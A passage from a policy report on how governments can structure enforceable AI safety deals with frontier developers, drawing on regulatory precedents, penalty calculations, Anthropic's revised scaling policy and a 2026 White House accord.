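Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the Fish and Wildlife Service had also tried to replace inspections with cooperative programmes. Each agency has had legal trouble with a bargain of its own.

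The EPA launched Project XL in November 1995 to let a factory negotiate its own environmental rules if it promised "superior environmental performance". Congress had not passed a law for the project, so the EPA had to fit every bargain into existing statutes. Several of those statutes let private citizens sue polluters, so the EPA's consent alone could not fully protect a company.

Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues surveyed companies and EPA offices in autumn 1998 for *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*. Developing an agreement cost the average facility $350,000 and the EPA's regional office another $110,000. (Blackman and Mazurek's *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999), which covers 11 projects, gives a similar total as the cost "per firm", but that figure evidently includes the EPA's share.) Negotiations with local residents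 and other interested groups, which critics had blamed for the cost, accounted for only about a fifth of it. About half came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from its headquarters. Krupnick and colleagues named the EPA's management problems and the uncertain legal basis as key contributors.

The most ambitious proposals also cost the most. Every proposal in the expensive half of the sample was for either an agreement covering several sites or freedom from applying for a new air permit whenever production changed, in exchange for a cap on total emissions. Krupnick and colleagues concluded that the programme favoured large companies and discouraged the innovative proposals it was meant to attract. They also pointed out that a company facing high negotiating costs needs more relief before it will sign, which leaves the regulator less room to demand better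 performance.

A $350,000 cost would matter little to a frontier developer compared with months of talks with officials who could not give final approval or did not know what counted as superior performance. An AI agency can make sure its officials know what counts by defining safety investment before talks begin.

The FDA's later attempt is the closest of these cases to AI because it concerned software. In 2017 the agency began testing whether it could appraise a medical software company and then review each of its products more lightly. It ended the pilot five years later. Its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concludes that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law.

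Only nine companies took part, because federal paperwork rules require White House approval before an agency collects identical information from ten or more. The FDA could formally use the approach only in its review route for new types of device, which left it few products to study. Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies outside the pilot. It could not require participants to provide anything beyond what existing law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal of information, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to build a consistent method from it. Their products still went through ordinary review.

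New legislation would not have solved everything, because the FDA found that judging a company could not replace checks on the cybersecurity and clinical performance of every moderate-risk product. A developer with an excellent safety programme can likewise train a dangerous model, so relief should not excuse it from testing each model. Still, the legal obstacle was foreseeable, since at least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the necessary authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

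### What each part of government can promise on AI

| Who makes the promise | What it can offer | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| President, by executive order | Priority for federal land, contracts and information, within existing law | A new order at any time |
| Federal agency | Lighter inspection under its own rules, or a contract that a statute allows | A court, if the agency lacked authority or skipped public comment; new leadership |
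| State | Relief from its own AI law, and limits on lawsuits under its own law | A later legislature, or a federal law that displaces the state's |
| Congress | Tax credits, preemption and federal limits on liability | A later Congress, which may owe damages if the government signed a contract |

An executive order is the fastest way for the government to make a promise, but it is also the quickest to revoke. President Biden's order on leasing federal land for data centres lasted six months. An order that exceeds the president's powers may also be challenged in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

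The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, has no rules of its own to relax. The June 2026 draft bill would have established the Center in law and given it $300 million over three years. Without such a law, it can offer developers little beyond technical help.

Relief from state AI laws is already worth little, and a federal law could make it worthless. If California excused a developer from fines under its AI law for five years and Congress displaced that law in the second year, the developer's rivals would get the same relief without doing any safety work.

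Congress can make the broadest promise, but not easily. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president who wants a deal soon will therefore have to build it from contracts and other benefits that existing statutes allow.

### Savings banks and the cost of changing the law

A government can also make a lawful promise and then change its mind. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) arose from the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s. In 1985, the federal insurer of savings banks had $4.55 billion in reserves, but regulators estimated that closing all the insolvent savings banks would cost $15.8 billion. So they persuaded healthy banks and outside investors to take over failing ones. Between 1980 and 1986, they arranged more than 300 such mergers and closed only 48 banks.

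The regulators could not afford to pay the buyers enough cash, so they offered lenient accounting. Suppose a failing bank had assets worth $950 million and debts of $1 billion. A buyer that took on both could record the $50 million shortfall as an asset called goodwill and count it towards the capital it had to hold against losses, even though no real money backed it.

In 1989, Congress barred savings banks from counting this goodwill. Three buyers sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for having too little capital, and the third survived only because private investors put in more money. In July 1996, seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

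Four of the seven reasoned that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if Congress changed the law, not to prevent the change, which no agency could do. Congress therefore kept all its power to regulate, but the government had to pay for the consequences. The other three objected that almost any contract can be described as a promise to pay if something goes wrong. They asked whether the government had promised a particular treatment in unmistakable terms, and decided that it had. A safety deal can satisfy both groups by describing the relief precisely and stating who pays if a later law removes it.

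The government also argued that it should not be liable for a general law passed in the public interest. The four justices replied that even a general law would not excuse it here, because the purpose of the agreements was to settle who bore the risk of a change in the rules. An AI developer whose contract did not assign that risk to the government would be in a much weaker position.

Damages came too late to save the two liquidated buyers. The ruling took seven years, and lower courts then had to work out how much the government owed. The Justice Department also had to determine, in *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements*, which public fund should pay. In a later case from the same crisis, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Congress had breached the government's duty of good faith by taking away promised benefits, but allowed only the damages available under the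 original contract. A payment that arrives seven years later would do little to help a developer that loses its relief while racing its rivals to the next model.

Congress had good reasons for ending the lenient accounting. A House committee found that accounting "gimmicks" and lower capital requirements had hidden the industry's worsening condition, and one estimate put the public cost of the crisis at $140 billion by 1995. The regulators had traded away a safety rule for help with an emergency, much as an AI agency might trade away liability. *Winstar* is reassuring because it means a government can sign a binding contract and still withdraw dangerous relief if it is willing to pay.

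### Assurances for landowners

The Endangered Species Act can stop landowners from building on or logging their own land, which is a more severe restriction than any AI law places on a developer. In 1982, Congress let the government issue permits to harm some protected animals during otherwise lawful work if the owner followed an approved habitat conservation plan. Few owners applied. According to CP&DR, a planning newsletter, each plan had to include a clause letting federal agencies change its terms whenever they thought it necessary, so owners saw little point in paying for one.

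The government needed these landowners, because more than half of the protected species had 80% of their habitat outside federal land. In August 1994 it announced a policy called "No Surprises". Once an owner had a permit and was following the plan in good faith, the government would not demand more land, more money or new restrictions on land use, even if a species needed more protection because of unforeseen events. The government would have to provide any extra protection itself.

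The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998) made the policy a regulation. The agencies credited the policy with a significant increase in landowners' interest, compared with the years after 1982, when they approved only a handful of plans. Enforcement and land prices may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assurances. Still, owners' earlier reluctance is what we would expect if they feared hold-up.

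Many of the more than 800 comments on the proposal came from people who objected that wildlife got no matching certainty. Some doubted that the agencies would have the money to step in when a plan failed. Without that money, the species bears the risk. A similar promise to an AI developer would leave the public exposed to any new danger that the government had not budgeted for.

Under the version the agencies proposed in 1997, they could alter how an owner managed the land already set aside for wildlife if circumstances changed, but could not take more land without the owner's consent. A new statute or court order could also override the permit if it specifically required this. An AI deal could similarly fix the total a developer must spend but let the government redirect the money towards a new danger.

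The agencies repeated OSHA's mistake with the rule on when they could revoke a permit. A court threw it out because they had not properly asked for public comment, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2004) explained when it restored the rule, effective January 2005. An agency that follows the proper procedure for a firm promise but not for the exit terms can be bound by the promise with no valid way out. Thirty years after the original policy, a 2024 rule in the Federal Register was still moving parts of these programmes from policy documents into regulations to reduce uncertainty.

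### Intel's grants become shares

In November 2024, Intel (2024) announced that the Commerce Department would award it up to $7.86 billion for chip factories in several states. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion, and President Trump wanted something in return for the rest. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters he had said to Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company".

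Intel agreed, and the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). It paid about $8.9 billion for them, using grants it had already awarded. Of this, $5.695 billion was due under the existing grant agreement, and the rest came from a separate programme for secure chips, according to a filing by Intel (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the money "was already committed under the Biden administration", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

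This resembles hold-up, because Intel had planned factories around a grant and then had to give up shares to collect the rest of it. But Intel also benefited by getting the money sooner, and it announced that the government would give up its right to recover the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. On August 27, Intel and the Commerce Department amended the grant agreement (Intel, 2025). The amendment removed several of Intel's obligations, including project milestones and workforce policies, according to TipRanks' *Intel Amends Funding Agreement with U.S. Commerce*.

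Intel's existing shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company, and the public gave up conditions that had come with the money. Under *Winstar*, a company in Intel's position might have a claim in court, but a company that depends on the government for permits, purchases and trade policy has strong reasons to renegotiate quietly. If a future president wanted shares in the invented developer, the two sides could drop the $800 million safety target as part of the new bargain, because the parties to a contract can always agree to change it. Congress could make this harder by requiring the government to publish any amendment and accept comments on it before it takes effect.

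### What a firmer promise is worth

An unreliable promise raises the amount that the developer of the $400 million data centre needs each year. If the developer is certain of five years of relief, it needs at least $120 million a year: $80 million to recover the building cost and $40 million to run the centre. If there is instead a 20% chance after each year that the government withdraws the relief, which would close the centre, the developer can expect only about 3.4 years of relief and needs about $159 million a year.

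The government could instead promise to repay the unrecovered part of the building cost if it withdraws early. It would owe $320 million after one year, $240 million after two, and so on down to nothing after five. The developer would then accept $120 million a year again. If the 20% estimate is right, the government would pay about the same on average with or without this clause. But the clause is cheapest for a government that expects to keep the deal, since doing so would save it $39 million a year, or $195 million in total.

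Compensation should cover the money spent on safety and exclude the lost value of the relief. If it covered the lost value at the original price of $150 million a year, a developer that lost its relief after two years could claim $330 million (three years of relief, less the running costs it no longer has to pay) instead of $240 million, and the extra $90 million would be profit. If the relief was a liability shield that turned out to be dangerous, the government would be paying the developer for losing its protection from liability for harming people. An agency will also need a statute that lets it make such a promise and specifies a fund to pay for it. In *Winstar*, the justices had no serious doubt that the savings-bank regulators had the authority to guarantee buyers against changes in the rules.

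A shorter term gives the government more freedom without any risk of damages, but the developer has less time to recover its costs. For a two-year deal, it would need $240 million a year for the same centre, twice as much as for a five-year deal. Short deals make more sense for spending that the developer can stop at any time, such as computing power for safety research. But they make the ratchet worse if officials use each renewal to demand whatever the developer achieved last time. Officials could instead base the next target on other developers' performance or on changes in the risk, so that a developer's success does not raise its own target.

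Putting the relief in a statute protects it from the next president but also makes it hard to tighten. Congress took years to end the savings banks' special accounting, even as their deposit insurer ran out of money. A statute for frontier AI could reduce this problem by fixing the relief and the compensation while letting an agency update the tests developers must pass.

Limits on the use of disclosed information take little effort to set up, but they can easily be too generous. The SAFE Act, a 1999 Senate bill, is a useful model. It would have exempted an employer from civil penalties for a year if the employer passed a check by an outside safety consultant. A U.S. Senate report explains that OSHA could still have inspected the workplace at any time, ordered the employer to fix a hazard, and removed an employer from the program for not acting in good faith.

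An AI deal could similarly rule out fines for a problem that the developer found and promptly reported, while leaving the government free to order a fix or stop a release. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts, so an investigator who learned of the same problem from a victim or a former employee could still act on it. Otherwise a developer could make all its embarrassing documents useless in court by handing them over. Deliberate violations would get no protection. Commercial secrets need a separate rule. The FDA, for example, published only general findings from its nine software companies because the law barred it from disclosing their confidential information.

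This is still a lot to ask of a developer, since an order to stop a release could cost far more than a fine. But no government should promise to ignore a dangerous model just because its developer was honest about it. At most, it can fairly offer to lift the order once the danger has passed, and to let the developer challenge it quickly before an independent body.

### Terms for reopening a deal

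The government most needs the right to tighten a deal when a danger is new, but new dangers are also the hardest to describe in advance. The clause that discouraged landowners gave agencies complete freedom to tighten terms, and "No Surprises" greatly limited that freedom. An AI deal could list the events that allow changes and set a price for each.

| Event | What the government may do | What it pays the developer |
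|---|---|---|
| A new kind of danger appears | Redirect existing safety spending and update the tests | Nothing |
| A model crosses a capability threshold named in the deal | Require additional safety work | The extra cost above an agreed limit |
| The relief itself proves harmful | Withdraw it for future conduct | The unrecovered cost of safety investment made for the deal |
| Serious harm is imminent | Suspend a model or its release at once | Nothing, if an independent review confirms the danger |
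| The developer concealed a relevant danger | Withdraw the relief | Nothing |
| The developer does better than it promised | Make no new demands until the term ends | The agreed relief, without reduction |

The limit on extra work lets both sides plan. Suppose they set it at $80 million a year, a tenth of the hypothetical developer's $800 million target. The developer would pay for any increase up to that amount and could include it in its initial price. If a new model crossed the threshold and needed $200 million of additional testing, the government would have to cover the remaining $120 million with money or relief, or accept less testing. Officials should therefore set money aside when they sign, which would answer the objection that landowners' critics raised about unfunded promises.

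A small panel of technical experts, chosen in the same way as the auditor, could rule within 30 days on whether a threshold has been crossed. Neither the agency nor the developer should decide this alone, because an agency that wanted a cheaper deal could declare an emergency, and a developer would rarely agree that its own model was dangerous. Until the panel rules, the government could suspend a release but could not change the payments. The developer could also use the panel, for instance to replace a test that newer models had made meaningless.

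How firmly a government should commit to relief depends on the kind of relief. It can safely lock in a tax credit for five years, because the worst outcome is wasted money. A liability shield puts other people at risk, so the government should be able to withdraw it at short notice. After withdrawal, the shield should protect the developer only for what it did while the shield was in force. The developer will value such a shield less and ask for something more in return. A government that cannot provide more should offer a tax credit or a grant instead of making the shield permanent.

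The terms should require a developer to obey any new safety law that applies to all frontier developers, even during a fixed term. If the new law takes away the developer's relief, the compensation schedule applies. If the law only makes its models more expensive to release, the developer bears that cost like everyone else. Without this rule, a company could sign a modest deal mainly to escape a stricter law, and the public would be rewarding it for avoiding duties that its competitors had to meet.

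## Making the developer's promise hold

A developer can break its side of a deal more easily than a government can, because its managers can move chips from safety research to model training in a day. The danger is greatest when the relief comes first. If the hypothetical developer received five years of relief at $200 million a year as a single $1 billion payment at signing, it could spend the extra $500 million on safety for one year, then stop and keep the remaining $500 million.

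Legal relief can outlast the safety work in the same way. The freeze on state laws in the June 2026 draft bill would have expired after three years, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives no end date for the July bill that followed. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let a Commerce Department official raise the size thresholds for its duties but not lower them. A developer that fell below a raised threshold would escape the federal duties, while states might still be unable to impose new ones.

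### What a developer can lose

The mildest remedy is payment on delivery, in which the government pays only after the auditor has confirmed the work. A developer that stops spending gets nothing for that year, and the government has nothing to recover. But the developer must pay for the work first and trust the government to reward it later. An escrow account protects both sides, although it works only for money and not for legal relief. The government puts $200 million into a bank account at the start of the year, and the bank sends it to the developer if the auditor approves the work or returns it to the Treasury if not.

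The government can also stage the relief so that it grows as the developer keeps its promise. For example, it could give $100 million in the first year and add $50 million each year, reaching $300 million in the fifth. The total is still $1 billion, but a developer that quits after one year has received half as much as it would have under equal payments. With legal relief, the government could lighten inspections first and grant a liability shield only after two good audits. Staging gives the developer little reason to comply in the final year, when it has no later stage to lose.

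A clawback takes back relief that the developer has already received. After three years of equal payments, the developer would have $600 million to lose. Legal relief is harder to take back, because an injured person may have missed the deadline to sue. The law that creates a liability shield could exclude any period in which the developer was in breach, and could extend victims' deadlines to match. But even a full clawback leaves the developer with the money it saved by skipping the safety work.

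With a deposit or bond, the developer risks its own money from the start. It might place $500 million with a bank and get it back in instalments as it passes its audits. If it could earn 10% on that money elsewhere and the bank pays 4%, the deposit costs it $30 million a year. The government doesn't have to sue to collect, and the money is there even if the company has failed. American coal companies must post bonds before they start mining, to pay for restoring the land. Some states let large companies simply promise to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI deal should require cash or a bank guarantee, even from a developer that looks rich.

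A penalty can take more from the developer than it gained. Personal certification goes further by making individual executives answerable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, but a prison sentence punishes the executive personally. An AI developer's chief executive could sign a similar yearly statement that the company had spent the promised money and given its safety teams their share of compute. The terms would have to be clear enough to certify. At OpenAI, for example, someone would have had to define "20% of compute" before anyone could certify that the Superalignment team had received it.

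Under certification, executives can be punished only for false statements. An executive who openly announces that the company has stopped spending on safety has not lied, so the deal also needs a penalty for the shortfall itself. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the lead auditor but not from the developer's executives. It also prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they publish with new models, but the penalty is a fine on the company.

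### How large the penalty has to be

Breaking the promise saves the hypothetical developer $500 million a year. Suppose the auditor has a 40% chance of detecting the breach, and that the developer then loses relief worth $200 million as well as paying the penalty. A risk-neutral developer has no reason to cheat if:

chance of detection × (penalty + relief lost) ≥ money saved

Dividing $500 million by 40% gives $1.25 billion. Subtracting the $200 million of lost relief leaves a minimum penalty of $1.05 billion for each year of breach. Without any penalty, a developer in breach would lose only $80 million of relief on average, so the threat of losing it would deter only shortfalls smaller than that.

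| Chance that the developer is caught and punished | Smallest penalty that deters a $500 million breach |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2.3 billion |
| 40% | $1.05 billion |
| 60% | $633 million |
| 80% | $425 million |
| 100% | $300 million |

Better auditing is a cheap substitute for a bigger penalty. Raising the chance of detection from 40% to 80% cuts the necessary penalty by more than half, and the audits described earlier would cost a few million dollars a year.

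The penalty could also be lower if the developer gains something from its own safety work. In the accident example, the extra spending saved the developer's owners an expected $300 million a year. A developer that believed this would gain only $200 million by cheating, and a penalty of $300 million would be enough. Officials can't safely rely on the developer believing this, because a developer that fully believed it would need less persuading to do the work.

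At the June draft's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, about a third of the fine needed to deter it. The developer's expected loss would be 40% of $565 million, or $226 million, so it would still gain $274 million by cheating. That fine would deter the breach only if the auditor had an almost 90% chance of catching it.

Lawyers disagree about how severe the draft's fine was. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called it a vast expansion of the caps in state law, which IAPP read as limiting a company's total liability for an incident to between $1 million and $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggested that the draft might be less stringent than the state laws, because those laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day and a state might enforce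 several violations on the same day. IAPP has the better argument for a single long breach. The dispute matters less for several simultaneous breaches under the July bill, which sets the limit for each violation and counts every day separately. A developer with three separate violations lasting all year could owe $1.095 billion, just above the necessary penalty.

The hypothetical developer's shortfall might not count as a violation, because neither bill sets a level of safety spending. The developer could write the $800 million target into its published safety framework, which both bills would require it to follow. But the July bill would let it make a major change to the framework if it published a justification within 30 days, so it could delete the target and then stop spending. The deal itself has to prevent this, for instance by requiring the government's consent to any change.

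A daily fine is also a poor fit for a yearly target. If the developer misses the target on December 31 and makes up the difference in the second week of January, a court might count only a few days of violation. A penalty proportional to the shortfall avoids this problem. At $2.10 for each missing dollar, a $500 million shortfall would cost the full $1.05 billion, and a $20 million shortfall would cost $42 million. The auditor and the developer will sometimes disagree about whether a project counts as safety work, so the penalty should not apply to spending that the developer fully disclosed and classified in good faith.

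The July bill contains a penalty of the right size, but for a different violation. If the commerce secretary orders a developer to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a developer that ignores the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, the fine for one violation would reach $1.05 billion in 105 days. Wilful violations would also be crimes. The bill was still before a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

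Both bills would also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. For a developer that can easily afford the fines, an injunction could matter more, because a court can keep increasing the penalties for defying it. But an injunction cannot undo past violations. If the auditor finds in March that the safety teams went without compute for the whole previous year, the developer may already have released the models those teams should have tested.

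### Conditions on industrial support

Governments have long given companies money in return for things other than safety, such as exports. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that South Korea's industrial subsidies worked because the state demanded performance in exchange. From the 1960s, the government controlled the banks, directed cheap loans to manufacturers and expected them to meet export targets. Companies that performed well got more credit and licences to enter profitable new industries. The government let some badly managed companies fail, including the carmaker Shinjin, whose business later passed to the Daewoo group.

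Exports were a good measure because a Korean company could not easily fake sales to foreign customers. An AI agency has nothing as reliable, although chip logs come closer than most safety benchmarks. The Korean government also had powers that a democratic one lacks, and rival business groups were ready to take over from a company that failed. Even so, the government could discipline companies only to a point, and the debts of the largest groups contributed to the financial crisis of 1997.

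In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik classify the conditions that governments attach to support. A condition can require a company to make its product affordable and widely available, work towards a public goal (directionality), share its profits with the public, or reinvest profits in areas such as research and training. They also distinguish fixed conditions from ones that the two sides negotiate and revise, and consider how the government monitors performance. The hypothetical developer's $800 million target is a fixed directionality condition. The list of tests it must run would have to be negotiable, because the tests will become outdated.

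Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded semiconductor factories in the United States, carried several of these conditions. The Commerce Department paid the grants in stages as companies reached construction and production milestones. A company that materially expanded advanced chip production in China within ten years could have to repay its whole grant. Recipients of more than $150 million had to share part of any returns far above their forecasts, up to 75% of the grant. The department also favoured applicants that promised not to buy back their shares for five years, so that they would have more to invest.

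A safety deal could copy the milestones and the requirement that the developer repay everything if it commits one clearly defined act. Profit sharing is less useful, because an agency that earns more when a model sells well has a reason to regulate that model less strictly.

Wisconsin's agreement with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn shows both the protection that payment on delivery offers and its limits. In 2017, the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a display factory that was supposed to bring $10 billion of investment and 13,000 jobs. The contract set a minimum number of jobs for each year. Foxconn missed the minimum for 2018 and received no credits. For 2019, the state's development agency counted 281 eligible employees, against a minimum of 520, and refused to pay. In April 2021, the two sides replaced the contract with a much smaller one, worth up to $80 million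 in return for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment.

The state withheld its tax credits, but the village of Mount Pleasant and Racine County had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes for the site. Their protection was Foxconn's guarantee that it would pay property tax as if the site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built there. A government that gives an AI developer land or a power connection before any safety work begins takes a similar risk and should ask for a similar guarantee.

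Foxconn paid no penalty to the state for abandoning its plan. That is tolerable when a company promises jobs, because the state doesn't pay for jobs that never appear. But if an AI developer abandons its safety work after the government has agreed not to pursue a stricter law, the public loses both the work and the law.

### Whether officials will use the remedies

A $1.05 billion penalty won't deter a developer if officials won't impose it, and governments rarely impose their harshest penalties on large companies. Officials might hesitate because federal agencies may depend on the developer's models, its executives can argue that a large fine would help China, and those who negotiated the deal would have to admit that it had failed. The government dropped Intel's milestones in exchange for shares, which shows how easily it can give up a condition once it wants something else from the company.

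If officials act on only half of the breaches that auditors detect, the chance that a breach is detected and punished falls from 40% to 20%, and the necessary penalty rises to $2.3 billion. Officials may be even more reluctant to impose a penalty that large.

Giving several officials the power to enforce a developer's promise only partly secures it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who had asked to receive developers' reports could sue for the act's fines. But if the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue over the same violations while the federal case was under way. If a state sued first and the US attorney general followed, the court would have to pause the state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore hold off a state's lawsuit by filing its own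 and pursuing it half-heartedly.

Automatic terms are the stronger reply, because they make inaction hurt the developer instead of helping it. Wisconsin's agency counted Foxconn's employees and applied the minimum that both sides had agreed to, so it did not have to punish the company. A safety deal could end the relief each year unless the auditor certified the work, and could require the bank to pay the deposit to the Treasury on receiving an adverse report. An official who wanted to be lenient would then have to take a visible step, and the burden of going to court would fall on the developer.

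Automatic terms still leave some discretion, because someone has to decide what counts as safety work. That shifts the pressure to the auditor, which is another reason for the government to choose and pay the auditor. Both sides can also agree to rewrite the terms, as Wisconsin and Foxconn did, which is another reason to require the government to publish amendments in advance.

Some kinds of relief are hard to withdraw abruptly. A tax credit can lapse on a fixed date without harming anyone else. But if preemption lapsed overnight for one developer, the company might have to comply at once with state laws it had never prepared for, and a court might well delay the change. An adjustment period of perhaps 90 days would make the threat of withdrawal more believable.

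### Anthropic's pause pledge

A developer can drop a safety promise whenever it wants if no one can enforce it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time (Williams and Freund of GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On February 24, 2026, it released a new version without the pause commitment.

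Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it had become hard to show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such studies were finished. Second, federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety rules. Third, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

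Williams and Freund add two more of Anthropic's arguments. The company said that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

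Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, outside review of those reports in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It described the goals as targets that it would openly grade itself on, not "hard commitments".

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred openness about constraints to a pledge that the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomed the honesty but concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Both reactions are reasonable, since Anthropic admitted the problem before it faced the most expensive safeguards, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the original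 pledge. The only harm to the company that Williams and Freund identified was that some people trusted it less afterwards.

A binding deal could answer some of Anthropic's reasons better than others. A spending target or a share of compute is easier to measure than a capability threshold, and reporting bad news doesn't trigger it. It is also easier to keep, since spending $500 million a year is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development while rivals continue. A deal with one developer would not remove the problem of rivals, but it could set in advance what happens if they refuse to join. For example, the target might fall from $800 million to $600 million, with a matching cut in relief. Anthropic would then have had a fixed, limited concession instead of a general right to rewrite its promise.

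Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could still commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would be close to the invented developer's promise. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem for its retreat should push harder for regulation. In October, Anthropic was pitching a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish their findings and undergo independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill was one of several competing proposals in Congress, according to Baker Botts'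 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its reported terms include no minimum level of safety spending.

### The White House accord

The one-page accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 has four layers of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess it. An independent board committee must oversee the whole process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

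The accord does not appoint an auditor or set a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The reported terms also contain no spending target, deadline or penalty. Trump called the approach "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a two-week review and say it had kept its promise.

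The signatories received no formal relief in return. They may still have gained something, because the accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). If the accord made the $700 million law in the earlier example even five percentage points less likely, it would be worth $35 million a year to the hypothetical developer.

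The government has done little since then to carry out the accord. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and public interest groups, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about February 1, 2027). The force's tasks, as Crowell & Moring describes them, do not include checking whether the six companies keep their promises. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the law firm warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

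Anthropic's work with Accenture and METR partly meets the accord's call for outside assessment. But before signing the accord, Anthropic had already pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, so this work is weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. The commission might try the same argument against a developer that advertised audits and never carried them out, although it would have a harder case if the developer had carried out a weak audit. Federal agencies could act more directly by writing the audit promise into their contracts with the six companies, naming an acceptable auditor and withholding payment until the report arrived.

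## Deciding which developers to deal with

The White House accord covered six companies at once. A government could instead sign with one developer, or publish terms that any developer may accept. A deal with a single developer can fit that company's costs and risks, and it lets officials test an audit before they rely on it. But it invites favouritism and doesn't cover the company's rivals.

An open scheme offers every developer the same terms, which may be more generous than the largest developer needs and still not generous enough to attract a small one. In a collective deal, the industry promises a joint result and every member gets the relief. This can slow the race between developers, but each member can leave the work to the others, and members may break competition law by agreeing on what to do. The choice depends largely on how a company's rivals react when the government helps it.

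### How rivals react to a subsidy

Jensen, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, modelled that reaction. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its model perform better and making it safer:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. If either α or β is 0.5, quadrupling the compute for that work doubles the result. θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero, a powerful model is as easy to make safe as a weak one.

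A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety score is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a score of 4 means an 80% chance that it doesn't. The winner collects a prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers that are each 80% safe have a 64% chance of avoiding one.

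When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if:

θ > α ÷ β

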